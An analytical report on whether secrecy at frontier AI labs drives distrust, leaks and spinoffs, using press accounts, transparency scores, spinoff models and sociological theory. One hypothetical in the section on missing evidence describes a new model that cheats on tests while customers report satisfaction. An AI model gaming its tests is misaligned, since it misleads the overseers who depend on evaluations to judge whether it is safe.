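# Does secrecy make frontier AI organizations more likely to split?

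## What does the claim say, and how secretive are AI developers?

A frontier AI developer is a company or laboratory that builds the most capable general AI models. The best known of these "labs", as people in the field call them, are Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. AI researchers used to follow the academic practice of publishing their methods, so others could soon use a good result. Since about 2019, the leading labs have become more secretive about how they design and train their models and about part of their safety research. They also increasingly keep whole models for use only inside the company.

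Some critics argue that this secrecy makes the labs more likely to split. In their account, when a lab keeps information from people who want it or believe they need it, those people come to distrust the leadership or one another. Some then talk to the press, some go to a rival, and some leave together to found a competing lab. If they are right, a lab that tightens its secrecy to protect a lead will lose part of that lead through the people it shut out.

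Secrecy does not always lead to distrust or departures. Staff may accept secrecy that seems justified to them, as employees of drug companies and chip makers do. They may also distrust their managers but stay for the pay or the work. Secrecy can also drive people out without causing distrust, since a scientist whose papers wait months for approval loses professional credit even if she trusts the chief executive. A count of departures from secretive labs is therefore weak evidence, and a useful test has to specify which kind of secrecy and which kind of departure it covers.

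### Kinds of secrecy, kinds of exit

External confidentiality keeps information from people outside the organization, such as rivals, the public or governments. OpenAI practised it in 2023 when it published a technical report on its model GPT-4 without stating the model's size. Compartmentalization limits what each person inside the organization sees to what their job requires, like the "need to know" rule of intelligence agencies. OpenAI applied it to the project that became its o1 model. Concealment here means that leaders hide decisions, risks or intentions from staff or a board who have a reason to be told. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI director, has said that the board learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. Contractual silence comes from agreements that bar current or former staff from disclosing information or criticising the organization. In *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers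 saying?*, Platformer offered such agreements as one reason why the charges made by a group of OpenAI whistleblowers in 2024 had so little substance.

These practices probably have different effects. A recruit knows before signing that the lab will not publish its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Once hired, she encounters compartments every day, when colleagues change the subject. Concealment doesn't affect her trust until she discovers it, but it may then damage it badly. A secret can also fall into two categories. If a lab runs a powerful model in-house without telling the public or its own board, it is both keeping the model secret from outsiders and concealing it from the board.

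Most exits are ordinary turnover and have no bearing on the claim. A defection is a move to a direct rival, or secret work for one. In one small example, Ethan Knight left Meta's core AI team after less than a month and returned to his former employer, OpenAI (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *Mark Zuckerberg says this Superintelligence Labs team has a flat leadership structure*, 2025). A leak is any unauthorized disclosure to outsiders, whatever the motive. Whistleblowing is disclosing information to expose danger or wrongdoing. It isn't always a leak, because some channels are authorized. OpenAI's policy on raising concerns, for example, affirms that employees may report to government agencies, but distinguishes raising a concern from revealing a trade secret.

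A spinoff is a new organization whose founders left an existing one in the same field. A split requires a dispute, which either leads a group to leave or breaks the organization into hostile camps. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Google's long-time chief scientist Jeff Dean and three senior colleagues left in August 2026 to launch a startup called Discovery Loop. It describes low morale at the lab but no particular quarrel behind their exit, so on that evidence Discovery Loop is a spinoff and not a split. The difference matters for the claim because founders with a good idea and willing investors will start companies however secretive their employer is.

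### What would count as evidence

If secrecy causes splits, secrecy should tighten first, and then trust should fall, as shown in surveys or in what staff write at the time. Leaks and exits should follow, and they should be more common than in a similar lab or team that stayed open. People who leave should also name hidden information among their reasons, and this testimony is stronger if they give it before they have a new venture to promote. Labs do not publish the records needed for a clean comparison, so most of the evidence comes from piecing together dates and testimony.

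Leaks may cause secrecy, so it matters which came first, but OpenAI's clampdown on internal information shows how hard the order is to establish. The company had been tightening security since 2024 and sped up after January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released a rival model, according to the Financial Times text that OODA Loop reproduced in *OpenAI clamps down on security after foreign spying threats*. OpenAI accused DeepSeek of "distillation", which means training one model on the outputs of another. The timing suggests that suspected theft led to secrecy, but OpenAI said that the measures were part of a broader investment in security and did not respond to any specific incident, as The Decoder noted in *OpenAI is ramping up security*. Stopping engineers from discussing a project in the corridor also would not have prevented distillation, which needs only a model's answers, and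 any customer can collect those.

Security and exits can also rise together because of a common cause, without either driving the other. When a lab has something worth stealing, it tightens security, and rivals offer its staff large sums to leave. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026), a study of how laws treat models that companies use in-house, notes that such models become high-value targets because they may be more capable than anything on sale. Wilkins, in *Increasingly Paranoid OpenAI Has Installed Fingerprint Scanners and Airgapped Systems*, pointed out that news of OpenAI's clampdown arrived during a poaching drive by Meta, with signing bonuses reportedly as high as nine figures, and suggested that the poaching might explain the clampdown. The clampdown was under way a year before the poaching drive, so the poaching can't explain how it began, but the overlap is still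 a good reason for caution in attributing exits in mid-2025 to secrecy.

Looking at who leaves can help distinguish the two explanations. If secrecy embitters people, the ones it shuts out should leave, whereas rivals hiring people for what they know should want those on the inside. Knight, who belonged to Meta's most guarded team, fits the second explanation, but one engineer's case doesn't prove it.

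Leaks are also hard to measure fairly, because a lab that publishes its methods has few left to leak. Secretive labs would therefore have somewhat more leaks even if their staff were content.

### What the labs stopped publishing

OpenAI began in 2015 with a promise to share its research. In February 2019 it announced GPT-2, a model that could write passable paragraphs, but held back the full version, saying that people might use it to mass-produce deceptive text. It released larger versions in stages and the complete model that November, and publicly defended this temporary secrecy. By contrast, in its 2023 report on GPT-4, OpenAI withheld details of the model's architecture, hardware, training data and training method, citing competition as well as safety.

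Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of disclosure. The average score was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 41 in 2025. The last drop is partly an artefact, because the researchers changed the indicators that year and set a higher bar. A clearer sign of growing secrecy is that 30% of the companies they approached agreed to submit a report on themselves, down from 74% the year before. Six companies, including Google, OpenAI and xAI, scored zero for basic information about their models.

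Transparency scores differ widely between companies, with IBM at 95 and xAI at 14. Meta's score fell from 60 to 31 in a year. Stanford HAI concluded in *Transparency in AI is on the decline* that disclosure depends mainly on how much each company chooses to value it, with little pressure from the industry either way. This variation helps test the claim about splits, because we can check whether more secretive companies split more often. But the index measures only what outsiders can see, so a company could score well and still withhold information from its own engineers.

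The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had tightened its rules on publishing research. "Strategic" papers on generative AI now wait six months before release, and researchers often have to convince several colleagues that a paper should be published. *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (Slashdot, 2025) quotes a current researcher: "I cannot imagine us putting out the transformer papers for general use now." Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's language models, in 2017. *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* (Sherwood News) relays former staff's claims that the lab also held back work showing weak performance by Google's own models and work exposing flaws in OpenAI's. DeepMind replied that it remained committed to publishing.

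DeepMind has since lost people, which could be taken as evidence for the claim. The data firm Zeki, whose figures Nolan obtained, used public information to track 20,900 researchers and engineers at ten companies. DeepMind's hiring fell from about twelve researchers and engineers for each one who left in the second quarter of 2023 to about two in the third quarter of 2026. Zeki's founder, Tom Hurd, noted that the decline coincided with the new publication rules, and his researchers think the rules may have weakened one of the lab's main attractions.

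The case is weaker than it looks. The figures start two years before the embargo became public, and over the same years the lab shifted from open-ended research to building Google's Gemini products. One former engineer told Nolan that people who joined before 2023 thought they were joining a research lab "and suddenly they were asked to build products for Google." Five current and former staff blamed the recent exits on cash offers from rivals, frustration over Google's position in the AI race, falling morale and the chance to own shares in companies about to go public, but did not list secrecy as a cause.

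Comparing labs doesn't help the claim much either. Zeki put the ratio for 2025 at 3 to 1 for Meta, 5.7 to 1 for OpenAI and 22 to 1 for Anthropic, so OpenAI, with its internal compartments, did better than DeepMind does now. The ratio also depends heavily on how fast a company hires. Anthropic's research and engineering staff has been growing by about 152% a year and DeepMind's by 27%, so Anthropic would look good on this measure even if its employees were restless. The leavers' destinations are perhaps more informative. Of those who left DeepMind in the past year, 21% went to Meta and 14% to OpenAI, neither of which offers an escape from secrecy. Another 25% went to Anthropic, where researchers seem to have more freedom to publish. At most, then, the DeepMind record gives some support to a version of the claim in which secrecy does harm by depriving researchers of scientific credit, and distrust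 plays little part.

The usual excuse for secrecy fits safety research badly, because if a lab learns how to stop models from deceiving their users, everyone gains when its rivals learn it too. *On closed-door AI safety research*, an essay by a participant in the MATS training programme for safety researchers, collected what current and former employees were willing to say. Its author is confident that the frontier labs keep some safety research internal, but much less sure why. Calvin French-Owen, who had worked at OpenAI, wrote in July 2025 that most of its safety work goes unpublished, but Leo Gao, a researcher there, said that most of the work bearing on extreme risks is published. Steven Adler, who had left OpenAI, recalled pushback on several projects that drew attention to such risks. A former policy researcher found it much harder to publish work that identified a problem without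 offering a solution. Two senior researchers at Anthropic said they were fairly free to publish, limited mainly by the time it takes to write a paper.

Most of this may have ordinary explanations. Good papers take weeks to write, some safety findings would help a competitor build stronger models, and details of a successful attack on a released model should stay private. The essay suggests another motive, which it calls safety hoarding. A lab may want to be the only one that can reassure corporate customers or meet a strict future law. The clearest evidence for such a motive comes from self-driving car companies, where interviewees told Sandhaus and colleagues in 2025 that they regarded knowledge about safety as a competitive edge. That AI labs share this motive is still conjecture. For the claim, it matters whose papers are blocked. Adler and the policy researcher had joined to work on risk,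 and people like them learn something about their employer from a blocked safety paper that they would not learn from a blocked paper on chip efficiency.

### Walls inside the labs

OpenAI limits access to its projects through a system called "information tenting", which the Financial Times first reported in July 2025 and SiliconANGLE summarized in *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025). Only people whom the company has "read into" a project, a phrase from the intelligence services, may see its code and data. For o1, OpenAI's first model to reason at length before answering, the rule also covered conversation. According to McKay's *Inside OpenAI's Security Lockdown*, staff without clearance could not discuss the project, then code-named Strawberry, with those working on it. Cleared staff had to be careful what they said in shared offices and check that a colleague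 was also cleared before discussing the project.

Besides the tents, the measures included fingerprint scanners at some doors, computers with no connection to outside networks, and a rule that internal systems stay offline unless someone approves the connection.

The tents made it harder for teams to work together and slowed development. "It got very tight – you either had everything or nothing," one person told the Financial Times, adding that the company had since learned to tell people what they needed to know and leave out the rest. This suggests that the friction came from crude early rules and that OpenAI could ease it without abandoning compartments. SiliconANGLE and the other outlets that retold the story report annoyance, but none of them connects a resignation, a leak or a new company to the tents.

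In 2025 Mark Zuckerberg hired about 50 star researchers into a Meta unit called TBD Lab and seated them near his desk. Huang reported in *The People With Power at Meta Superintelligence Labs* that two layers of security and badges with special privileges separated the wider organization from the rest of the company. A reporter for the newsletter Sources walked through the area and confirmed the badge rule in *I saw Meta's new AI lab*. Meta's internal organization chart named other employees but not the unit's members, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted by ChatGPT Is Eating the World in *Meta's Superintelligence team gets off to rocky start* (2025). The Decoder wrote that the unit kept its strategy secret even within Meta. OpenAI's tents separate people by project, so an engineer outside one may be inside another. Meta's arrangement separated a highly paid group from everyone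 else, so resentment of the secrecy would be hard to tell from resentment of the pay.

Safe Superintelligence, which OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever founded with two partners in 2024, may be the most closed of all. It publishes almost nothing and says it will sell no product before it has built a safe superintelligence. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that the company discouraged staff from naming it on LinkedIn and had visiting job candidates leave their phones in a container that blocks signals. People who dislike such rules presumably do not apply, so the most secretive labs may hold together best because they recruit people who do not mind secrecy, which makes labs hard to compare. Even so, one of the founders, Daniel Gross, soon left for Meta, where Sources reported seeing him among the researchers in the restricted area.

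Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2023 that compartmentalization is the best way to protect the secrets of training a model. He said that a company of a thousand people in which everyone knows every secret is certain to contain both a leaker and a spy. He was attributing leaks to openness inside the company, which is the opposite of the critics' claim. His only support was the reasoning that a secret is more likely to get out when more people know it, which assumes that excluding people does not make them more likely to talk.

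### Models that stay inside

The newest form of secrecy covers the models themselves. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) define internal deployment as making an AI system available only to the organization that developed it. They expected the practice to spread because AI researchers are the scarcest labour in an AI company, so a model that can do their work is worth more for speeding up the next model than for answering customers' questions. The lab furthest ahead gains most from using a model this way, so it has reason to keep the model to itself and not talk about it.

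Researchers asked about this leaned the same way. In *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), half of the 20 participants who gave a clear answer expected labs to keep models capable of AI research internal, and a fifth expected public release. Participants also named pressures against secrecy, including the need for revenue, a culture of boasting, and insiders leaking milestones, which would limit how long such secrecy could last.

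Using a model in-house before release is not secretive in itself. OpenAI, for example, spent six months testing and adjusting GPT-4 before releasing it. Anthropic disclosed that staff had used its Mythos model widely during the later stages of development, and it published test results before release (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026, *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*). California's statute SB 53 requires quarterly summaries of the catastrophic risks that developers see in their internal use of models, and a European code of practice requires a description of how a model has been used. But Charnock and colleagues point out that neither specifies what developers must reveal about these deployments. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that outsiders know particularly little about systems that companies use only internally.

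More than two dozen people told Mills for *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (2026) that by late 2026 the two companies held unreleased models far more powerful than anything they sold. The article also reports that an Anthropic mathematician had used one of them to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Staff were debating whether to stop releasing frontier models and keep them for internal use, and some wanted to stop training new ones. Internal models do not always have the same safeguards as public products. Alan Chan and Sam Manning, research fellows who have written with leading scientists at both companies, told Gioino for *'We can't trust them completely'* (2026) that in many cases "internal safeguards have not been deployed." An Anthropic spokesperson acknowledged to Mills that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe."

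The employees who spoke to Mills come closer to the critics' chain than the DeepMind figures or the story of the tents, because their case includes secrecy, distrust and disclosure. The companies were keeping powerful models from the public. Several employees said that executives had lost touch with the severity of the risks, and some feared that profit would take priority. People then described the internal debate to a reporter. But nobody had hidden the models from the employees with direct knowledge of them. By their own account, they distrusted their leaders because they had seen that the models were dangerous and had doubts about what executives would do with them. External confidentiality made their knowledge newsworthy, but a company that published everything might have had the same quarrel in public.

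## How could secrecy cause a split, and how could it prevent one?

The employees who spoke to Mills distrusted their leaders even though they had seen the models that worried them. Other disputes begin because people have different information. Secrecy probably makes these disputes worse, but it may keep together people who would disagree even if they had the same information.

### How missing evidence becomes a dispute

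Suppose a lab's head of research and a safety researcher start with the same opinion of a plan to let a new model work unsupervised. The head of research hears from product teams that customers are happy with the model, while the safety researcher watches it cheat on tests. After a few months, the head of research is confident in the plan and the safety researcher is alarmed, though both have reasoned sensibly from what they have seen. Sharing what they know would bring their views closer, but if secrecy rules stop each from seeing the other's evidence, they will still disagree.

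Withholding evidence is not quite enough to keep sensible colleagues disagreeing, though. *Spinoff Entry in High-tech Industries* (Klepper and Thompson, 2005) cites a result by the game theorist Robert Aumann that all but rules out lasting disagreement between rational people who talk to each other. An honest colleague's opinion is itself evidence. If one colleague stays confident after hearing how worried another is, the worried one should infer that the other has seen something reassuring, even if she can't show it to him. Their disagreement can last only if they can't exchange opinions, or if one thinks the other is dishonest or a poor judge. OpenAI's rule against discussing o1 with uncleared colleagues barred staff from sharing opinions as well as documents.

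The German sociologist Georg Simmel gave an example of such drift in 1906. Persecution drove the Waldensians, a Christian movement, into secrecy in the thirteenth century. They could no longer hold regular assemblies, so they lost their unity of doctrine and broke into branches that were often hostile to one another. Simmel blamed their lack of the strong central authority that most secret societies have. Persecution might have scattered them even without secrecy, but the example shows how secrecy can split a group by stopping its members from meeting.

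### A model of splits without secrets

People can also split even when they share everything they know. *Disagreements and Intra-industry Spinoffs* (Klepper and Thompson, 2009) presents a mathematical model of how this happens, to explain why employees in industries such as cars and semiconductors so often leave to found competitors.

In the model, a team of managers runs a firm that must choose a strategy, represented by a number *x*. The best strategy is another number, *θ* (theta), which nobody knows. The firm is worth *A* − (*x* − *θ*)², where *A* is its value if *x* equals *θ*, so doubling the distance between *x* and *θ* quadruples the loss in value. The managers all start with the same best guess of *θ*, zero, and in each period every manager receives a signal equal to *θ* plus a random error. They then tell one another their estimates. Each manager knows how the others form their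 estimates, so hearing a colleague's estimate is as good as hearing the average of that colleague's signals. The firm then adopts a weighted average of all the estimates, in which a manager's weight is her influence.

A manager's disagreement, *Δ* (delta), is the distance between her own estimate and the strategy the firm adopts. She believes the firm loses *Δ*² by not following her estimate. She leaves once *Δ*² reaches *k*, the cost of founding a new firm.

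If the managers judged one another correctly, their estimates would converge and nobody would leave. Klepper and Thompson therefore assume that one manager has better information than the rest, with a variance lower by a fraction *α* (alpha), and that only she knows this. Her colleagues think her information is as good as theirs, so they give every signal equal weight, while she gives a colleague's signal only 1 − *α* times the weight of her own.

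An example using the values from one of the paper's plots shows the effect. There are five managers with equal influence, *α* is 0.4, *k* is 1, and both the initial uncertainty about *θ* and the error in an ordinary signal have a variance of 100. Suppose that in the first period one manager's signal is 30, her four colleagues' signals are all 0, and everyone hears all five. Her colleagues combine the signals into an estimate of 3, while she arrives at 4.4. The firm settles on about 3.3, which is 1.1 below her estimate. The square of that gap is about 1.3, more than the cost of founding a firm, so she leaves.

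A split is more likely when *α* is larger, when the team was more uncertain at the start, when she has less influence and when founding a firm is cheaper. It can't happen if she makes every decision herself. The risk begins at zero, rises as signals come in, and later falls as all the managers' beliefs approach the truth, so some firms never split. A takeover or a new chief executive can make her leave at once by reducing her influence, because she will no longer accept a gap she had previously tolerated.

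In this model, noisier signals for everyone delay splits but don't change the chance that one ever happens. So if a lab gave all its staff poorer information and they kept pooling what they had, any split would come later but be no more likely. Secrecy would make a split more likely only if it interfered with that pooling or with how staff judge one another.

Secrecy could plausibly either cause a split or prevent one. In Klepper and Thompson's model, leaders underrate a colleague because they can't tell how good her information is, and compartments hide the track record that would show them. Klepper and Thompson also assume that managers report their beliefs honestly. They acknowledge that managers who disagree may have reason to mislead one another, but they set that problem aside. Concealment brings it back, because an employee who suspects that her leaders aren't being fully honest will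 discount what they tell her, and the two sides' beliefs will stop converging.

The model simplifies the decision to leave. Its dissenter leaves as soon as the gap is wide enough, but a real one might gain by waiting, because the next batch of evidence could close the gap. An employee has reason to stay another six months if she expects to learn the reasons for a decision by then, but not if she expects never to learn them.

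Klepper and Thompson can explain splits without secrecy, which is the biggest difficulty for its critics. In their earlier paper, they also argue against a rival theory in which an employee hides a discovery from her employer and starts her own company to pursue it. They found that the employers of leading spinoffs' founders often knew exactly what the idea was and did not want it. They considered whether employees might have revealed only part of an idea for fear that the employer would copy it, but thought this unlikely because the founders were so frustrated by the rejection. More openness would not have helped a founder whose employer had already heard the idea and turned it down.

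### How silence comes to look like bad faith

When leaders announce a decision without giving reasons, staff have to guess at them. The more often honest leaders would have explained such a decision, the more suspicious staff should be. Suppose an employee thinks there is a 10% chance that leaders made a decision for a discreditable reason. Suppose also that leaders never explain decisions made for discreditable reasons, but explain 80% of those made for good ones. If she hears no explanation, she should raise her estimate to 36%. If a security rule stops leaders from explaining 90% of the decisions they make for good reasons, she should raise it only to 11%.

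Routine secrecy may do little harm to trust, but unusual silence from a company that is usually open can do a lot. If a lab never discusses its chip orders, staff learn almost nothing from its silence about the latest one. They learn much more when a lab that holds weekly meetings about its safety tests cancels the meeting on its newest model.

Secrecy does more harm when employees discover it. An employee who finds out about one hidden decision will wonder how many others she has missed, and she may begin to doubt earlier assurances that were honest. Leaders will then find it hard to regain her trust by talking to her, because she discounts what they say.

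### Insiders and outsiders

Secrecy also changes how people see one another, whatever the secret is about. Simmel observed that people value a possession more when others can't have it, and that they tend to assume anything secret is important. He wrote that even in a school class, a small closed group comes to think of itself as an elite, and the other students' resentment confirms the group's view of itself.

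In a lab, staff cleared for the main project may start to discount the views of colleagues who aren't, because those colleagues "don't know the full picture". The uncleared staff can't rebut this, because it's true. They may then overestimate what the cleared staff know, or suspect that the secrecy is an excuse to avoid criticism. Both groups get worse at judging how good the other's information is, and in the model, that kind of misjudgement drives the dissenter out.

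Simmel thought that secrecy itself creates a temptation to betray, because a secret gives its holder power that she feels most strongly when she reveals it. If he was right, we should expect leaks even from insiders who have no grievance but enjoy being in the know. The idea is speculative, and Simmel supported it with observation and anecdote rather than systematic evidence.

He also argued that a secret unites insiders even as it separates them from outsiders. Members of a secret group are hard to replace, and a quarrel could lead one of them to reveal the secret, so they have good reason to avoid conflict. He added that a small group reaches agreement more easily when it deliberates in private.

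The effect of secrecy therefore depends heavily on where a lab draws the boundary. If it keeps its methods from outsiders but lets all its staff see them, the whole company is the group that shares the secret. If it restricts information between projects, each project becomes its own group, loyal to itself and perhaps wary of the others. The first arrangement would probably produce solidarity and the second factions, although managers can weaken the factions by moving people between projects.

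### When complaint fails

People who are unhappy with an organization can leave it or stay and try to change it, responses that the economist Albert Hirschman called exit and voice in a 1970 book. In his account, loyalty makes people more reluctant to leave, which gives voice more of a chance. Hirschman (1974), in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, argued that complaining usually takes time and effort, so most people would rather someone else did it. But when a matter affects the public, taking part can become a reward in itself. In his examples, customers switch brands if a food starts to taste worse or a car is ugly, but they protest if the food endangers their health or the car is unsafe.

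He was writing mostly about customers and shareholders, but his reasoning applies fairly well to employees. Staff who think a model is dangerous should be more inclined to stay and argue than staff who dislike the canteen or the share options, who will look for another job. He described how, similarly, American universities that owned shares in companies accused of pollution or racial discrimination generally tried to change a company's policy before they considered selling. A book by John Simon and colleagues that grew out of the debate at Yale recommended selling only after such attempts had failed.

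Secrecy can cut this process short. An employee can't make a specific complaint about test results she isn't allowed to see. Even if she can see them, she may be forbidden to show them to colleagues who would support her, or she may have no way to reach the board. Once she has nobody left to persuade inside, she can resign or take her complaint to outsiders. If this is how secrecy drives people out, those who leave over safety should have a record of unsuccessful internal complaints, and those who never tried to complain probably left for some other reason.

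Leaders also lose information when people resign instead of arguing. Hirschman contrasted the detailed information in a complaint with the "bareness and blankness of silent exit". He also noted that dissatisfied customers may circulate among equally poor suppliers, so that each supplier gains new customers as fast as it loses old ones and never notices the problem. Labs that hire from one another could be in the same position. Contracts that require silence make this worse, because managers never hear why people resigned.

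Some people who are prevented from complaining give up and stay instead of leaving. Others never learn of a problem and so have nothing to complain about, which means a well-kept secret may prevent a quarrel that would start if it came out.

### How secrecy makes leaving harder

Hirschman came to think that he had underestimated how much people lose by leaving. When a manufacturer has spent months teaching a supplier to make a specialised part, both lose that investment if the manufacturer switches suppliers, so both have reason to work out their differences. Similarly, a researcher who has spent years mastering a lab's private tools has skills that are worth less elsewhere, so she has a motive to argue before she resigns.

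Compartments add to the cost of founding a competitor. Someone who knows only how a lab filters its training data can't rebuild the lab's best model, because she doesn't know how her colleagues designed the network or tuned the training run. She must recruit people from the other compartments or work out their methods herself. In Klepper and Thompson's model, this raises *k*, which makes splits rarer.

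A split also requires a group, and compartments make a group harder to assemble. Simmel described a Czech secret order, the Omladina, whose structure came to light in a trial in 1893. It had leaders called "thumbs", each with four subordinates called "fingers". The fingers under one thumb knew only each other, and only the first thumb knew all the other thumbs. The obvious purpose was to limit what any one traitor could betray, but the structure would also have made a mutiny difficult, since a discontented member could not find out whether members elsewhere were discontented too. Compartments in a lab are much weaker, because employees can meet after work and know many of their colleagues by name. The compartments may still keep employees from learning that others share their doubts.

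Secrecy also makes it harder for rivals to know whom to hire. Any competitor can learn from a published paper who invented a method. If a lab publishes nothing and leaves its best researchers off the organization chart, as Meta did with TBD Lab, a rival may have to bid for people without knowing what they contributed. Investors have a similar problem with a founder whose work they can't inspect. Klepper and Thompson assume that a dissenter forms a company when people outside the firm can evaluate her idea better than her managers can, and secrecy makes it less likely that outsiders can do so.

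Compartments restrain junior staff more than the senior people who are best placed to start a rival. Senior people usually know what several compartments contain, and hiding the organization chart does not hide their reputations. In the industries that Klepper and Thompson examined, the founders of leading spinoffs were often senior managers or top engineers. A former colleague who has already moved can also tell a rival who the good researchers are.

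### Disputes about facts and disputes about values

A small calculation shows how these forces can work against each other. The example is original to this report and uses numbers chosen to keep the arithmetic simple.

Suppose a leader and a researcher are each estimating the value of a strategy. Both start with a normal prior with mean 0 and variance 1. Each then receives four private signals, each equal to the true value plus an independent error with variance 4. By Bayes' rule, the best estimate from *m* signals is their sum divided by *m* + 4. The researcher leaves if the two estimates differ by more than 1.

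If they share nothing, each of them adds up four signals and divides by eight. Subtracting one estimate from the other cancels the true value and leaves only the errors. The difference has a variance of 8 × 4 ÷ 64, or 0.5, so the estimates differ by more than 1, which is enough for a split, about 16% of the time. If each shares two signals, both know six. The four signals they have in common also cancel, which leaves a variance of 4 × 4 ÷ 100, or 0.16, and about a 1% chance of a split. If they share all eight signals, their estimates are identical and the researcher stays.

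The two may also want different things, and leaving may be harder for someone who knows less. Suppose that, even with the same evidence, they would rate the strategy 1.2 apart, perhaps because the researcher cares more about a small risk to the public. Suppose also that the gap she needs to leave is 1 divided by the share of the eight signals that she knows, so it is 2 if she knows four signals, 1.33 if she knows six and 1 if she knows them all. The chance of a split is now 13% if they share nothing, 37% if each shares two signals and 100% if they share everything.

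That version changes two things at once, so the table also shows each change separately, along with a smaller difference in values.

| Difference in values | Gap needed to leave | Nothing shared | Two signals each shared | Everything shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Always 1 | 16% | 1% | 0% |
| None | Larger if she knows less | 0.5% | 0.1% | 0% |
| 1.2 | Always 1 | 61% | 69% | 100% |
| 1.2 | Larger if she knows less | 13% | 37% | 100% |
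| 0.8 | Larger if she knows less | 4% | 9% | 0% |

When the two disagree only about facts, secrecy by itself always makes a split more likely. But if secrecy also makes leaving as hard as the example assumes, the chance of a split falls from 16% to 0.5%. When their values differ by 1.2, openness makes a split more likely even if knowing less doesn't make leaving harder, because errors in the evidence sometimes hide the conflict and sharing removes them. Full openness makes a split certain only if the difference in values is large enough to justify leaving. With a difference of 0.8, full openness keeps the pair together, and sharing half the evidence makes a split most likely.

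Secrecy also does the most harm in the first row. The chance of a split is 8% when each person has one private signal. With forty each it is about 1%, because two people who study the same question for long enough will both get close to the right answer. Secrecy about facts should therefore do the most harm when people have seen enough evidence to form opinions but not enough to be sure of them, as in much of the argument about the risks of advanced AI.

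The example leaves out the possibility that the researcher doesn't know whether the leader shares her values, which matters in practice. If she knew his estimate and trusted it, she could multiply it by eight to recover the sum of his signals, and agree with him without seeing any of his evidence. But she can do this only if she knows that they want the same things. Otherwise, a bold decision might mean that he has seen reassuring results or that he cares less than she does about the danger, and secrecy prevents her from finding out which. She may then mistake a disagreement about facts for one about values, and resign because of it.

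When an employee disagrees with her employer, the employer could show her the evidence it has kept secret. That should narrow a disagreement about facts. But if they disagree about values, seeing the evidence will make her surer of her objection and better equipped to start a competitor.

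## What do studies of companies show?

Employees were leaving to found competitors long before AI labs became secretive. Klepper and Thompson collected studies of these spinoffs in industries such as cars, tyres, semiconductors, disk drives and lasers. In many innovative industries, more than 20% of new entrants were spinoffs, and the spinoffs consistently did better than other start-ups. We should therefore expect a fair number of new companies to come out of OpenAI and Google, whatever those labs' rules on secrecy.

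Successful firms produce more spinoffs than weak ones. Two studies of the disk drive industry found that firms with better technology had more spinoffs, even after adjusting for firm size. A successful AI lab could therefore have both more spinoffs and more to hide.

Spinoff rates also vary with a firm's age, ownership and leadership. Among car, laser and semiconductor companies and law firms, the rate rises until a firm is about 14 years old, then falls. OpenAI, founded in 2015, and Anthropic, founded in 2021, are still at ages when the rate rises. Rates are also higher around the time a company is acquired, especially if the buyer comes from another industry. Semiconductor firms that hired a chief executive from outside had more spinoffs, and a study of the whole Danish private sector found more spinoffs from firms that had recently changed chief executive. A fair test of secrecy's effect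 would compare labs of similar age and success that had not recently changed leadership, but there are too few frontier labs to do this well.

### Why founders left

Klepper and Thompson also used historical accounts and founders' testimony to record why the leading spinoffs in three industries began. Their automobile table covers nine companies that came out of Olds, Cadillac, Ford and General Motors between 1904 and 1921. Three began with a management dispute, two with a car that the employer rejected, two with a dispute over patents and one with a rejected buyout. The ninth began because its founder wanted to start a business.

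For example, Olds's head of sales, Roy Chapin, and its chief engineer, Howard Coffin, proposed a four-cylinder car. They left in 1906, when the family that controlled the company withdrew its support at the last minute. The patent disputes come closest to a quarrel about secrecy, but they were about how Cadillac used an engineer's inventions, not whether anyone had hidden something from him.

Fairchild Semiconductor, an early Silicon Valley company, had 24 spinoffs. The table gives causes for the six most prominent. Two groups left in 1961 because Gordon Moore, the head of research, did not see the full potential of integrated circuits, which put many components on one chip. Charles Sporck, the head of production, left for National Semiconductor in 1967, frustrated by meagre stock options and a lack of recognition from the parent company across the country. Moore and Robert Noyce left to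 found Intel in 1968, after tensions with the parent company and failures to bring new products to market. Jerry Sanders founded AMD in 1969 after a clash with a chief executive hired from Motorola. The last of the six, LSI Logic, followed a takeover.

Fairchild's research and manufacturing were separate, and Klepper and Thompson list this among the causes of its turmoil. The separation was not meant to protect secrets, but it suggests that a company can suffer when the people who invent things work apart from the people who make them, which is also a risk of compartmentalization.

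The three tables cover 30 spinoffs, and none lists secrecy as a cause. This is evidence against secrecy being a major cause of splits in general, but the tables describe each cause in only a few words, which weakens the evidence. "Management conflict", for example, could easily include a complaint that managers hid things. Eight employees left William Shockley's laboratory in 1957 to found Fairchild itself, and the table lists the causes as a disagreement over silicon transistors and a conflict with management. According to histories of the laboratory, Shockley also kept one project secret from much of his own staff and demanded lie-detector tests after a minor accident. So secrecy may have contributed to this split even though it isn't listed in the table.

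The founders were also mostly senior people, whom secrecy would have shut out least. Its effects might show up among less prominent people who left, such as the founders of Fairchild's other 18 spinoffs. The tables include only companies that had a spinoff, so they can't show whether secretive companies had more spinoffs than open ones.

### Laws that protect secrets

Changes in the law offer better evidence about cause and effect, because individual companies do not choose when they happen. Courts and legislatures in American states have changed the rules on trade secrets at different times. Economists can therefore check whether people in a state behaved differently after its law changed, compared with people elsewhere.

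The most contested of these rules is the doctrine of "inevitable disclosure", which lets a court stop someone from taking a job with a competitor because she could not do it without using her old employer's secrets. In the best-known case, from the mid-1990s, PepsiCo sued William Redmond, a sports drinks manager who had accepted a job at Quaker, the owner of Gatorade. Redmond had never signed a non-compete agreement, a promise not to work for a rival for some time after leaving, but the court still kept him out of the new job for more than five months. Dogan and Slater (2023), in *The Long Shadow Of Inevitable Disclosure*, note that the judges relied partly on a finding that neither Redmond nor Quaker had given reason to trust them with what he knew.

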